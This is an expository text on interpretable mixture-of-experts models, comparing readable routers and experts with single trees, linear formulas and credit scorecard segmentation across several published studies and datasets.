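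| Model | Numbers in the model | Numbers behind one prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear formula | 31 | 31 | 1,499 |
| One soft tree of depth 5 | 993 | 156 | 1,181 |
| 20 linear experts, linear router | 1,640 | 1,051 | 1,299 |

The third column assumes the past errors are already known. For the mixture, it includes the whole router and one expert, because showing that an expert was selected requires comparing its score with the other 19. For the tree, it includes the five branching points on one path and a leaf, assuming the tree predicts from its most probable leaf alone. Frosst and Hinton found that averaging over all the leaves is slightly more accurate, but then every branching point contributes to every prediction, and the reader needs all 993 numbers.

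The single tree is shorter than the linear mixture by either count, and its error is lower. The mixture of 20 trees is more accurate but very long. If each expert were as deep as the single tree, the experts alone would contain 19,860 numbers. No one could hold that model in mind, even though every step is a weighted sum.

### Four smaller tables

Ismail and colleagues also tried the fully readable version on four datasets without a time order, where two or three experts were enough. The first three tasks are to predict which customers will leave a telephone company, which tumours are malignant and which card payments are fraudulent. The measure for these is the AUC, which shows how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones and is 1 for a perfect ranking. The fourth task is to predict FICO scores, the credit scores common in the United States, and its measure is again the root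 mean squared error.

| Dataset | One linear model | One additive model | Mixture | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer churn (AUC) | 0.849 ± 0.005 | 0.852 ± 0.006 | 0.860 | 2 linear |
| Breast cancer (AUC) | 0.995 ± 0.005 | 0.995 ± 0.006 | 0.999 | 2 linear |
| Card fraud (AUC) | 0.975 ± 0.010 | 0.980 ± 0.002 | 0.980 | 3 linear |
| FICO score (error) | 4.344 ± 0.056 | 3.490 ± 0.081 | 3.370 | 2 soft trees |

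The gains over the best single interpretable model are small, and there is no gain on card fraud. The comparison is also loose, because Ismail and colleagues took the single models' results from earlier publications. The churn and breast cancer results match the benchmark of InterpretML, a software package for interpretable models. The fraud and FICO results match those of Agarwal and colleagues, who averaged over five splits of the data. Ismail and colleagues used one split, with 20% of the cases for testing. For breast cancer that is about 114 patients, too few to tell scores of 0.995 and 0.999 apart with any confidence.

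The table also lists decision trees at 0.824 for churn and 0.992 for breast cancer. In InterpretML's benchmark, these are the results of random forests, which average many trees and are not readable. The comparison therefore includes no single decision tree for either task.

One linear model of churn with 20 features has 21 numbers. Two linear experts have 42, and a linear router between them reduces to one inequality with another 21. The reader has three times as many numbers to read for an AUC that is 0.011 higher. That could be worth it to a company with millions of customers, and all 63 numbers still fit on a page.

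The card-fraud model is also short, but hardly anyone could understand it, because the publishers protected the data by replacing nearly all the original columns with 28 mathematical combinations of them. Agarwal and colleagues remark that linear models, shallow trees and additive models are interpretable only if their features are. This applies equally to the mixture and the models it is compared with.

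On the FICO data, a readable router did not reduce accuracy. The mixture's error was 3.370 with a linear router and 3.380 with a neural one. The large loss of accuracy from readable routing on Rossmann is therefore specific to that problem.

### The electricity formula

Ismail and colleagues forecast the hourly electricity consumption of 321 customers. A single linear formula had mean squared errors of 0.167, 0.188 and 0.224 for horizons of 24, 48 and 168 hours. A mixture of ten linear experts with a linear router reduced these to 0.158, 0.180 and 0.217, an improvement of 3 to 5 percent. Using a neural router instead did not reduce the error further at any horizon.

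Across all the forecasting tasks, which also included air temperature and transformer oil, the readable mixture had a lower error than the single linear formula in 24 of 27 comparisons. The size of the difference varied widely. In one transformer task, the mixture reduced the error from 0.390 to 0.260, but in another the single formula had the lower error, at 0.069 compared with 0.078 for the mixture.

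The full electricity models use the previous 336 hours. A linear formula over that many readings has 337 numbers for each hour it forecasts, and ten experts have 3,370 before the router comes in. To show what a complete explanation looks like, Ismail and colleagues therefore print a much smaller model with two experts and three past readings. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the readings one, two and three steps back, and let e₁ and e₂ be the past errors of the two experts. The router computes

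score 1 = −0.05x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.9x₃ + 0.38e₁ − 0.06e₂

score 2 = −0.03x₁ + 0.11x₂ + 0.08x₃ + 0.23e₁ + 0.05e₂

If score 1 is higher, expert 1 makes the forecast, and otherwise expert 2 does:

expert 1 = −0.049x₁ − 0.29x₂ + 1.17x₃

expert 2 = −0.081x₁ − 0.23x₂ + 1.13x₃

The two scores are hard to interpret separately. Subtracting the second from the first turns them into one condition, and expert 1 makes the forecast whenever

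−0.02x₁ − 0.08x₂ + 0.82x₃ + 0.15e₁ − 0.11e₂ > 0

The term 0.82x₃ usually determines which expert handles an hour. If zero stands for average demand, as it often does in prepared data, expert 1 handles most hours that follow high demand and expert 2 handles most hours that follow low demand.

The choice of expert matters little here. If all three readings equal 1, expert 1 forecasts 0.831 and expert 2 forecasts 0.819, a difference of about 1.5 percent. Readings of 1, −1 and 1 produce the largest gap possible for readings of that size, and even then the forecasts differ by only 0.132. A reader who ignored the router and always used expert 1 would rarely be far off. The complete model has 11 numbers once the scores are combined, while a single linear formula of the same kind would have three and might forecast nearly as well.

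A larger past error by either expert shifts the router towards that expert. The coefficient on e₁ is positive, which favours expert 1, and the coefficient on e₂ is negative, which favours expert 2. This is surprising, because one would expect a router to move away from an expert that has just been wrong.

A likely reason is that the two experts forecast almost the same values, so their errors rise and fall together. When both errors grow by one unit, the left side of the condition changes by only 0.15 − 0.11 = 0.04. The training data contained little evidence about the effect of one error without the other, so the separate coefficients may mean very little. Explaining them one at a time would describe the formula accurately but could still lead to a wrong conclusion about electricity demand.

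### Tracing one prediction through all the experts

Past errors also make a local explanation longer. Suppose expert 1 makes the forecast for three in the afternoon. Its formula explains the number, but to check why expert 1 was selected, the reader also needs e₂, and so has to know what expert 2 forecast earlier, even if the system never used that forecast.

On Rossmann, the router takes the past errors of all 20 experts as input. A reader who is given these errors can check the routing with the router's coefficients alone. To trace a prediction back to the shop's records, the reader has to apply all 20 experts to the previous day, compute 20 router scores and then apply one expert to the current day. That takes all 1,640 numbers, so the explanation of a single prediction is as long as the explanation of the whole model. Hard routing normally keeps local explanations short, but here it does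 so only if the reader accepts the past errors without checking them.

Two shops with identical features on the same day can also get different predictions because their recent histories differ. A manager who saw only the chosen experts' formulas would see that they differ but couldn't tell why from that day's data. What-if questions are also harder to answer. In the electricity model, changing an earlier reading can affect the forecast directly, through the router's coefficient on that reading, and through both experts' past errors.

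Ismail and colleagues concede that their mixture "might be harder to interpret" as a global explanation than a single interpretable model, because the reader has to follow both the choice among experts and the chosen expert's own explanation. They make this point next to the electricity formula, which involves two experts that nearly agree. The difficulty matters more for the Rossmann store sales data, where there are 20 experts.

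### The user study

Ismail and colleagues also tested their explanations on 15 people, who worked through a total of 77 samples from the Rossmann data. For each sample, a participant saw a shop's features and two explanations, one giving the weights of the expert that the mixture had chosen and the other giving SHAP values for a neural network's prediction. The participant then had to say whether each model's prediction would rise, fall or stay the same if a feature changed. In one example, a shop had 712 customers and the participant had to say how the predictions would change if it had 800.

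Participants answered correctly 69% of the time with the mixture's explanations and 42% with SHAP's. When asked which explanation they trusted more, they chose the mixture's in 87% of cases, SHAP's in 6.5% and neither in 6.5%. The trust figures add little, because Hase and Bansal found that people's ratings of explanations do not predict how much the explanations help them.

With three possible answers, guessing would be right about 33% of the time. If each sample produced one answer per explanation, 42% is about 32 correct answers out of 77, compared with about 26 from guessing. That difference could be luck, so SHAP may not have helped the participants. The gap between 42% and 69% is too large to dismiss as luck, although each person gave several answers, which are not independent.

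SHAP's poor result on this task is unsurprising. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that SHAP and similar methods can fail to beat random guessing when people use them to infer how a model behaves. The result holds for moderately rich classes of models, including neural networks. They add that running the model again on changed inputs can work better than many such methods. In this study, a second run with 800 customers would have answered the question directly.

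The instructions put SHAP at a further disadvantage, because they told participants that a positive value means that sales rise when the feature rises. This is true of a linear expert's weights, unless the change in the feature causes a switch to another expert, but it is not true of SHAP values, as the textbook chapter *Shapley Values* warns. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the feature's value and its average. Suppose each customer adds 8 euros to predicted sales and the average shop has 800 customers. A shop with 712 customers then gets a SHAP value of −704 euros for this feature. A participant who followed the instructions would wrongly conclude that more customers reduce predicted sales.

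The two models also differed greatly in accuracy. The mixture in the study had 20 experts and a linear router. With linear experts, that combination had an error of 1,299, compared with 458 for the neural network. Ismail and colleagues used only samples that both models had predicted correctly, which makes the individual questions fairer. But participants were still comparing a simple explanation of the mixture with a difficult explanation of a much more accurate model.

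The greatest limitation for comparing a mixture with a single interpretable model is that participants saw only the chosen expert's 30 weights and nothing about the router, according to the study materials in the appendix. A single linear formula would have produced the same kind of sheet, so the 69% measures how well people can use 30 linear weights. Participants did not have to work out which of the 20 experts applied. They also could not check whether going from 712 to 800 customers would send the shop to a different expert, in which case the weights on the sheet might give the wrong answer. A single linear formula's weights would have stayed valid for any number of customers, but Ismail and colleagues did not test any single interpretable model alongside the mixture.

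## Three small decision trees or one larger tree

The mixtures for store sales were too long to read because every expert and every routing score used all the features. In *Mixture of Decision Trees for Interpretable Machine Learning*, Brüggenjürgen, Schaaf and colleagues (2022) made the experts and the router much smaller. Their experts are ordinary decision trees, usually with no more than two questions on any path, and their router can work with only two features, so the whole model fits on a page. They also compared one of these mixtures with a single tree that had the same training accuracy.

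### Why trees benefit from a linear router

Because an ordinary decision tree tests one feature at a time, its borders on a plot of two features are always horizontal or vertical. It can only approximate a sloping border with a staircase, and each step requires another test. A linear router compares weighted sums of features, so the border between two regions can run at any angle.

A mixture can be much smaller than a single tree for the same policy, as Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues showed in *MoËT* (2019), which Brüggenjürgen and colleagues built on. In one example, an agent has to leave a square grid, and the right move is left from any cell below the diagonal and right from any cell above it. A single tree for this policy has 9 nodes on a 5 by 5 grid and 21 nodes on a 10 by 10 grid, counting both questions and final answers. The mixture needs one sloping line and two experts that each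 give a fixed answer, whatever the size of the grid.

However, one linear condition with two fixed answers is a linear classifier, which is a single interpretable model. The best small model that Vasic and colleagues found for balancing a pole on a moving cart is also a linear classifier. It checks whether a weighted sum of four measurements exceeds a threshold, and it matched a neural network's actions more than 99% of the time, compared with 97% for a tree of depth six. Both examples are better evidence for adding a linear condition to a tree than for having several experts.

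### How training divides the cases

The best borders and the best trees depend on each other, so Brüggenjürgen and colleagues start with random router coefficients and alternate between updating the trees and the borders. They first train every tree on all the cases, weighting each case by the router's weight on that tree for that case. Then they check how much probability each tree gives to the correct answer.

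Suppose the router gives three trees the weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for one case, and the trees assign probabilities of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5 to the correct answer. Multiplying each tree's weight by its probability gives 0.70, 0.18 and 0.05, which add up to 0.93. Dividing by this total gives new target weights of 0.753, 0.194 and 0.054. A tree gains weight on a case only if its probability is higher than the weighted average, which is 0.93 here, so the second tree loses a little weight despite its probability of 0.9.

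The router can't use these targets directly as its weights, because one set of coefficients has to produce the weights for every case. Brüggenjürgen and colleagues fit a linear formula to the differences between the targets and the current weights, add a multiple of its coefficients to the router's, and train the trees again. Chatterjee and colleagues later proved that any multiple below two brings the router's weights closer to their targets, or at least no further away. This does not guarantee the best division overall, so a different random start could give the reader different regions and trees.

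Training uses soft weights throughout, but Brüggenjürgen and colleagues chose hard routing for predictions because a combination of several trees is difficult to follow.

### A router drawn as a map

The router can use all the features or just two. With two, each tree's score has two coefficients and an intercept, and the regions have straight borders on a flat map. Users can pick two features they know well or let the software select two that seem important. The software colours the regions and plots the cases on them, so the reader can see which cases each tree handles.

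A two-feature router also makes many "what if" questions easier to answer. If the data have 27 features, changing any of the 25 that the router doesn't use cannot move a case to another region, so the reader can answer any question about those features from the case's own tree. If the router used all 27, the reader would have to check the routing after every change.

The map is less precise than the coefficients behind it. Brüggenjürgen and colleagues warn that a reader may misjudge which side of a border a case is on. They consider this rare, but when it happens the reader has to calculate the scores.

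### The steel plates

One of Brüggenjürgen and colleagues' datasets describes 1,941 steel plates by 27 features, and the task is to predict which of seven kinds of defect a plate has. The router uses the plate's thickness and a measure called Log_Y_Index to send each plate to one of three trees of depth two. This mixture gets about 68% of the training cases right. They compare it with a single tree that has the same training accuracy and 39 nodes.

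A tree of depth two has at most three questions and four answers, or seven nodes, so the three trees have at most 21 nodes in total. This count excludes the router, which has nine coefficients, three for each tree.

| | Mixture | Single tree |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | at most 9 | 19 |
| Answers | at most 12 | 20 |
| Router coefficients | 9 | none |
| Questions on the longest path | 2, after routing | at least 5 |

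Adding the nine coefficients to the 21 nodes gives 30 items, so the mixture is still shorter than the single tree, though by nine items instead of 18. Only differences between scores matter, so six coefficients would be enough. But a router that used all 27 features would have 84 coefficients, making the mixture much longer than the single tree.

The explanation of one prediction is short too. A reader finds the plate on the map and then answers two questions. In the single tree, at least one path has five questions, because four yes-or-no questions can lead to only 16 different outcomes and this tree has 20.

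But a single tree probably doesn't need 39 nodes to be this accurate. Brüggenjürgen and colleagues use the large tree as a negative example and don't present it as the smallest that reaches 68%. In *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching*, Upadhya and Cohen (2025) tested tuned single trees on what appears to be the same dataset, with 1,941 cases, 27 features and seven classes. Trees trained with the standard method were 61.5% accurate on new cases at depth three, 66.3% at depth four and 70.3% at depth six. Trees trained with a newer method that considers several levels of questions together reached 67.4% at depth three.

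A tree of depth three has at most 15 nodes, made up of seven questions and eight answers. The mixture's accuracy on new cases was 68%, so a single tree of that size may do about as well as a mixture with 21 nodes and a map. The two papers split the data differently, and the tree's result has a spread of 2.1 points, so the results don't show which model is more accurate, but they make it doubtful that the mixture is shorter.

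The training method matters because the standard one chooses each question for its immediate benefit, ignoring the questions that could follow. In *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?*, van der Linden, Vos and colleagues (2024) compared it with a method that optimises all the questions together. On 109 datasets with two classes each, the optimised trees were smaller and more accurate on average. They advise tuning both methods when comparing them.

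Whether a model is called a mixture or a single tree is also partly a matter of naming. Upadhya and Cohen define a kind of single tree in which a branching point can be a map of two features divided into three areas. A mixture of three trees with a two-feature router fits this definition, with the router as the first branching point. On two of their datasets, trees with two levels of these maps were about as accurate as trees with six levels of straight-line splits. They caution that the maps may take more effort to read than simple thresholds, and they have not tested the maps on people.

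### Results on eight datasets

Brüggenjürgen and colleagues also compared mixtures of three depth-two trees with single trees of depth two, three and four. The table shows the share of new cases that each model classified correctly. For the single trees, it shows only the best of the three results.

| Task | Mixture, two-feature router | Mixture, full router | Best single tree |
|---|---|---|---|
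| Age group of abalones (sea snails) | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Forged banknotes | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Breast cancer | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Quality of cars | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Choice of contraceptive | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Species of iris | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Steel defects | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Students' exam results | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.51 |

The mixture with the two-feature router beats the single trees on six datasets and loses on cars and students. Some of the wins are tiny. The iris test set, for example, has about 38 flowers, so a difference of 0.01 amounts to less than half a flower. On the students data, the mixture got 58% of the training cases right but only 45% of the new ones, so it had learned patterns that did not hold for new cases.

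The comparison also favours the mixture. Brüggenjürgen and colleagues tried 500 combinations of settings for it on each dataset and averaged the results of the ten best, but they trained the single trees with default settings. They argue that the single trees should use default settings because the trees inside the mixture do. Even so, the search tuned the mixture as a whole to each dataset, an advantage the single trees did not have.

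This seems to have made a difference. On the steel data, where the mixture has its largest lead, the tuned standard tree of depth four in Upadhya and Cohen's test scored 0.66 instead of 0.61. Chatterjee and colleagues trained mixtures of depth-two trees with the same fixed settings for every dataset, and these scored 0.92 on breast cancer and 0.93 on iris, no better than the untuned single trees in the table.

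Limiting the router to two features lowers the score only slightly on most of the datasets. On the contraceptives dataset, it raises the score from 0.53 to 0.58, perhaps because a simpler router is less likely to fit chance patterns. The cars dataset is the exception, with the score falling from 0.88 to 0.78.

The car data explain this exception fairly well. All six original features are categories, which the software turns into 21 yes-or-no columns. A router that uses two of these columns can distinguish only four groups of cars, so its map has just four points. Two questions in an ordinary tree would separate the same groups, so a tree of depth four could reproduce the whole mixture. The full router can add up evidence from all 21 columns, which would take a tree many questions. It makes the mixture ten points more accurate, but it has 66 coefficients to read instead of nine, and it can't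 be drawn as a map.

### The case against a short single tree

Brüggenjürgen and colleagues argue that a single tree short enough to read can mislead by oversimplifying, though they acknowledge that a mixture's explanations hold only within regions and that an account of all the data might seem preferable. People tend to accept one or two reasons as a full explanation of a complicated problem, which is what a short tree gives them. With a mixture, they have to consider several explanations for several subproblems.

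This is a good argument against the single tree of depth two, which classified only 53% of the steel plates correctly. That tree has only four possible answers, so it cannot predict all seven defects. The argument is weaker against a slightly larger tree that predicts as well as the mixture, because there is no reason to think it leaves out more of the pattern than the mixture does.

The lower questions in a single tree also apply only to the cases that reach them, but the first question applies to every case, which gives the reader a place to start. In the mixture, no tree applies to every plate, so the reader has to combine the map with all three trees to find out whether a feature generally goes with a certain defect.

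Brüggenjürgen and colleagues recommend using two to five experts, each a tree of depth two, and cite the limits of working memory as the reason for keeping the trees small. Vasic and colleagues were much less strict. They thought a person could easily follow a mixture of trees up to depth ten, where each tree can have 1,024 answers, if the mixture used few features.

Even the stricter advice allows quite large models. Five trees of depth two have up to 35 nodes, and a two-feature router for them has 15 coefficients. The total of up to 50 items can exceed the 39 nodes of the tree that Brüggenjürgen and colleagues give as an example of an unreadable model. Their limits therefore suit local explanations better than global ones.

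They ran no user study, so nobody read a map and three trees, or the 39-node tree, and answered questions about them. They name user surveys and detailed case studies as the first priority for further work.

### A different kind of model in each region

A small tree fits a region poorly if the boundary between the classes in that region slopes or curves. In August 2026, Chatterjee and colleagues therefore added linear and quadratic classifiers to the Mixture of Decision Trees. They compared the new mixtures with tree-only mixtures, using the same fixed settings for both and ten random splits for most datasets. The table shows the results with trees of depth two.

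| Task | Trees only | Three kinds of expert | Most-used expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species of iris | 0.93 | 0.95 | tree, 62% |
| Breast cancer | 0.92 | 0.91 | tree, 53% |
| Simulated control task | 0.94 | 0.93 | tree, 100% |
| Income from census data | 0.783 | 0.850 | linear, 90% |
| Origin of wines | 0.93 | 0.94 | quadratic, 50% |
| Party of members of Congress | 0.94 | 0.95 | quadratic, 50% |
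| Sonar echoes from mines or rocks | 0.69 | 0.71 | quadratic, 67% |
| Variety of rice | 0.92 | 0.93 | tree, 42% |

Most of the differences are no larger than the variation between splits. The exception is the census data, where the linear classifier had the largest weight in just over 90% of cases. Chatterjee and colleagues also test the dominant expert alone when its share is that high, so the score of 0.850 may come from a single linear classifier. A mixture of only trees reached 0.849 once its trees had depth three.

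Their eight artificial datasets follow the same pattern. Mixing the kinds of expert raised accuracy by three points or more on three of them, where the quadratic classifier had the largest weight in every case. Where the mixture relied on several kinds of expert, the gain was at most about one point. Offering different kinds of expert therefore seems to help mainly by letting training find one model that suits the whole dataset, and the reader may then not need a mixture.

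When the experts handle different regions, each region can have the simplest model that fits it. One straight line may replace a series of tree splits that approximate it in steps, so the reader sees the boundary's actual shape. In one artificial dataset, the true boundary is two straight segments that meet at an angle. The linear classifier handled most of one segment, the quadratic classifier most of the other, and the tree an area near the lower centre.

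The kind of expert does not reliably indicate the shape of the boundary, however. The second segment in this example is as straight as the first. In another artificial dataset, the best boundary is essentially linear, yet the router sent every case to the quadratic classifier. A quadratic formula can also produce a straight line, so the router does not have to choose the simpler expert.

The kinds of expert also differ greatly in length. In the rice data, which have seven features, a boundary between two classes takes eight numbers for a linear classifier and 36 for a quadratic one, because the quadratic formula also includes every square and every product of two features. The sonar data have 60 features, so the quadratic boundary has 1,891 coefficients, although the dataset contains only 208 recordings. Chatterjee and colleagues count all three kinds of expert as interpretable, but this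 formula is too long for anyone to follow. They acknowledge that they did not assess whether people find the explanations useful.

Comparing regions also becomes harder. If two neighbouring regions both have trees, a reader can check whether the same feature appears in both and how the thresholds differ, but a threshold in one region can't be compared this way with a coefficient in the next. The reader also has to know how to use every kind of model in the mixture, and in the experiment by Slack and colleagues, people followed trees more accurately than linear formulas. Because this system blends its experts' predictions, a reader working through a case near a border may have to use both a tree and a linear formula, then combine the results using the router's weights.

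## Credit scoring: one scorecard or one for each group of borrowers

Many lenders already use a mixture of experts whose router and experts are both readable, though they don't call it that. They use a few simple rules to sort borrowers into groups, a step the industry calls segmentation, and score each group with its own table of points, called a scorecard. The sorting rules act as the router and the scorecards as the experts. The routing is hard, meaning that exactly one scorecard produces each borrower's score.

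### Points and groups

A scorecard divides each of a few borrower characteristics, such as the number of recent applications for credit, into ranges and assigns points to each range. The borrower's score is the sum of the points for the ranges they fall into, so a scorecard is an additive model made of step functions. According to the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007), a scorecard usually uses eight to fifteen characteristics. At that time, Fair Isaac's Classic FICO score had ten scorecards, and a newer version had eighteen. A final step converts each scorecard's total to a common scale so that scores from different scorecards are comparable.

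FICO does not publish its points, but the Federal Reserve built a similar model for its report and published all of its points. It used the June 2003 credit records of 200,437 people and checked what had happened to them 18 months later. A person counted as "bad" if, for example, any account had fallen at least 90 days behind. The router first checks whether the person has three or more accounts and, if so, whether the record contains a serious blemish, meaning a major default, a debt in collection or a public record such as a bankruptcy.

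| Scorecard | Who is on it | Share of people | Went bad | Characteristics | Rows of points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin file | Two or fewer accounts | 9.9% | 34.8% | 8 | 43 |
| Clean file | Three or more accounts, no serious blemish | 58.9% | 7.4% | 8 | 76 |
| Major derogatory | Three or more accounts and a serious blemish | 31.2% | 64.7% | 10 | 85 |

The model has 204 rows of points, plus a starting value for each scorecard. To score one person, a reader answers at most two questions and looks up eight or ten rows. The router is much smaller than the experts, whereas in the linear mixture for store sales it had more numbers than all 20 experts together.

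A reader who wants the global picture has more work to do, because the same fact can have very different effects on different scorecards. The Federal Reserve's points give these comparisons:

| Difference between two borrowers | Thin file | Clean file | Major derogatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four credit inquiries instead of none | −73 | −16 | not scored |
| Last late payment three months ago instead of this month | +179 | +279 | +97 |
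| 70% of revolving credit in use instead of 5% | −87 | −63 | not scored |
| Accounts 24 months old on average instead of 6 | not scored | +104 | 0 |

An inquiry is a lender's request to see a person's credit record, usually because the person has applied for credit. A thousand points correspond to certainty of good performance, so four inquiries lower the predicted chance of good performance by 7.3 percentage points on the thin-file scorecard and by 1.6 on the clean-file one. The effect is probably larger for thin files because inquiries are a large part of what a lender can know about someone with only one or two accounts. The effect of inquiries has three different values in this model, whereas it would have only one in a single scorecard.

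### Moving to another group

When a thin-file borrower opens a third account, every line of the calculation changes at once. The lender with two linear experts had the same kind of jump at a region border.

FICO's customers have seen such jumps. In *FICO Scoring Buckets (or "Scorecards")*, forum moderator haulingthescoreup quotes an alert from FICO's monitoring service for people whose score fell on a day with nothing new in their credit report. One cause it gives is a move between categories over time, for example from people with a new credit history to people with a history of two to five years. It describes the resulting change as slight.

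myFICO's *Unexpected FICO® Score Changes* explains eight surprising cases, such as a score that falls after someone pays off a car loan, without mentioning a change of scorecard. FICO also studied people who had a serious delinquency removed from their records between May and July 2016. Their scores rose by 14 points on average, but 29% of them stayed the same or fell. FICO suggests that new late payments or higher balances during those months may have offset the benefit, and that old delinquencies had already lost most of their weight. Some of these people may also have moved to a different scorecard, but the published figures don't separate that effect from the others.

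Borrowers can't check for themselves, because the exact sorting rules are usually secret from both consumers and lenders, according to *To answer your credit score questions it depends*, an article on the consumer site Credit.com. Even a router made of two questions isn't easy to understand for someone who doesn't know the questions.

### Whether separate scorecards predict better

The industry disagrees about how much accuracy segmentation adds. FICO's *Model Management Best Practices* says that the best segmentation schemes "substantially improve a model's precision" while staying interpretable. Altair, a software company, says in *Credit scoring series part six* that segmentation rarely gives a significant gain and that analysts should make every effort to produce a single scorecard. Neither source gives figures. A thesis, *Segmentation based approaches for financial risk modelling*, notes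 that segmentation is widely used but that its effectiveness is poorly documented in the academic literature.

Bijak and Thomas ran the most direct test in *Does segmentation always improve model performance in credit scoring?* (2012). They used loan applications from two large British banks (7,835 and 39,858 customers) and credit histories from a European credit bureau (186,574 customers). For each dataset, they built one scorecard for everybody and three sets of scorecards for separate groups of borrowers. Every scorecard used logistic regression and at most ten characteristics.

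The three sets differed in how they formed the groups. Two methods, CART and CHAID, first grow a decision tree that separates customers with high and low default rates, and the analyst then fits a scorecard in each leaf. The third, LOTUS, chooses the splits and the scorecards together, so it can look for groups in which different formulas work well. The number of groups ranged from two to six, depending on the method and the dataset.

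Bijak and Thomas measured accuracy with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 for a score that ranks customers at random and 1 for one that ranks every defaulter below every good customer. The table shows the results on customers they had set aside.

| Dataset | One scorecard | CART groups | CHAID groups | LOTUS groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bank | 0.397 | 0.359 | 0.351 | 0.386 |
| Second bank | 0.635 | 0.618 | 0.622 | 0.634 |
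| Credit bureau | 0.807 | 0.808 | 0.805 | 0.803 |

The separate scorecards never did noticeably better on new customers. On the first bank's data, they were two to three points ahead on the customers used to build them but one to five points behind on new ones, so some of the patterns they had fitted were due to chance. That dataset is small, with only about 350 defaulters among the new customers, so the single scorecard's lead could also be partly luck. The credit bureau's data are stronger evidence because the sample is large and the customers came from many banks. On those data, all four models finished within half a point of each other.

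The tests have limits. The loan applications date from the 1990s, and the Federal Reserve notes that industry models usually use at least a million records, which could support more and finer groups. But Bijak and Thomas report an earlier study with the same result. They also cite a textbook estimate that segmentation usually improves performance by 5 to 10 percent, and add that banks often don't build the single scorecard needed for a comparison because they consider it a waste of time.

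### Groups that differ in risk and groups that need different formulas

Segmentation can add little even when the segments alone predict risk well. On the second bank's data, the CART tree alone, which gives everyone in a group the same predicted risk, had a Gini coefficient of 0.567 on the customers used to build it. The scorecards inside the groups averaged 0.502, and the tree and scorecards together reached 0.663. The single scorecard reached 0.657 on the same customers. The tree grouped customers by loan amount and purpose, and the single scorecard also assigned points for both.

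The Federal Reserve's model can be misread in the same way. Its accuracy measure, the KS statistic, is the largest gap between the share of bad borrowers and the share of good borrowers who fall below any given score. The model as a whole has a KS of 73.0, while its three scorecards average about 58, weighted by the number of people on each. The 15-point difference shows that the two sorting questions reveal a lot about risk. A single scorecard could also use that information, by deducting points for a serious blemish.

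Separate scorecards help when the same characteristic needs different weights in different groups. Bijak and Thomas showed this with artificial data in which one characteristic raised the risk of default in one part of the population and lowered it in the other, and a second identified which part a customer belonged to. A single scorecard scored 0.469 on new customers because the two opposite effects largely cancelled out. LOTUS split the population correctly, and its scorecards scored 0.633. CART and CHAID separated high-risk from low-risk customers, which grouped together customers for whom the first characteristic had opposite effects, and their scorecards scored 0.517. Bijak and Thomas think such reversals are rare in real lending, and doubt that one reversal would matter much in a scorecard with ten or more characteristics.

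Even then, a single formula can sometimes do the same job. Let g be 0 for one group and 1 for the other. The formula

score = a + bx + cg + d(g × x)

gives a + bx in the first group and (a + c) + (b + d)x in the second, so it is identical to two separate linear formulas. Now suppose there are ten characteristics, each with one weight, and only one of them needs a different weight in the second group. Two separate formulas have 22 numbers, including the starting values. The single formula needs 13: ten weights, a starting value, c and d. It also shows at a glance where the groups differ, which a reader of two formulas has to find by comparing them line by line.

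If all ten weights differ, the single formula also has 22 numbers, and eleven of them are corrections that the reader must add to the other eleven. Two scorecards are then easier to use because each borrower needs only one. Similarly, Bijak and Thomas call a single scorecard with all the interactions of one variable less understandable than several scorecards.

Lenders may also segment borrowers for reasons other than accuracy. A lender may have two years of payment history for existing customers and none for new ones, or may want to treat the groups differently. In the Federal Reserve's thin-file group, 47% of people had no figure for revolving credit use. A separate scorecard can leave out information that the record doesn't contain.

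### Many models with nearly the same accuracy

The credit bureau result, with four different models within half a point of each other, is an example of something Rudin considers common. Researchers call the collection of all models that predict almost as well as the best one the Rashomon set, after the film in which several witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. If L(f) is the error of model f, and f* is the best model of the kinds under consideration, the set contains every f with

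L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε

where ε is the loss of accuracy that the user would accept. Rudin argues that limited data usually leave this set large, and that a large and varied set probably contains a model that people can read.

The argument gives a reason to look for a readable model but doesn't guarantee that one exists, since a large set could consist entirely of complicated models. The set is certain to contain a readable model if simple models lie close enough together. Suppose the best scorecard has weights with many decimal places, and changing every weight by up to half a point never raises the error by more than ε. Rounding to whole numbers changes each weight by at most half a point, so the rounded scorecard must be in the set. If accuracy is more sensitive to the weights, rounding may raise the error by more than ε.

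Noise in the outcomes makes the set larger. Suppose a model would be wrong about a share e of borrowers if their circumstances never changed unexpectedly. Then illness, job loss or sudden good luck reverses the outcome for a share r of borrowers at random. The model's observed error becomes

e(1 − r) + (1 − e)r = r + (1 − 2r)e

With r = 0.25, a model with an underlying error of 4% is wrong 27% of the time, and one with an underlying error of 8% is wrong 29% of the time. The noise has narrowed the gap between them from four points to two. A lender who tolerates a loss of two points can now choose either model, and the simpler one is more likely to be among the candidates.

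The best-known demonstration began in 2018, when FICO released records of about 10,000 applicants for home equity credit lines and challenged researchers to explain a black-box model of who would repay. A Duke University team that included Rudin instead submitted a readable model that was as accurate as the neural networks they compared it with. The model groups 23 features into ten small scorecards, on subjects such as delinquency and inquiries, and combines their results into one risk estimate. FICO gave the team a special award.

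Like a mixture, the Duke model contains several small models, but it has no router. It applies all ten scorecards to every applicant, so nobody changes group. This makes the local explanation longer, since the reader has ten partial results to combine. The two-expert mixture that Ismail and colleagues tested on FICO data was only slightly more accurate than an additive model.

Both results concern noisy data in which each column has a meaning, and they may not carry over to other problems. In photographs, the correct label for an object is seldom in doubt, so noise hides little of the difference between models, and a single pixel means nothing by itself. Rudin limits the claim that simple and complex models often perform alike to structured data with meaningful features, though she also describes image classifiers designed to be interpretable.

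The claim does not hold for every table of meaningful features. On the store sales data, the neural network's error was less than half that of the best single readable model, possibly because sales on a given day are more predictable than whether someone will default within two years. On the census data that Chatterjee and colleagues used, by contrast, a single linear classifier may have done as well as the mixture.

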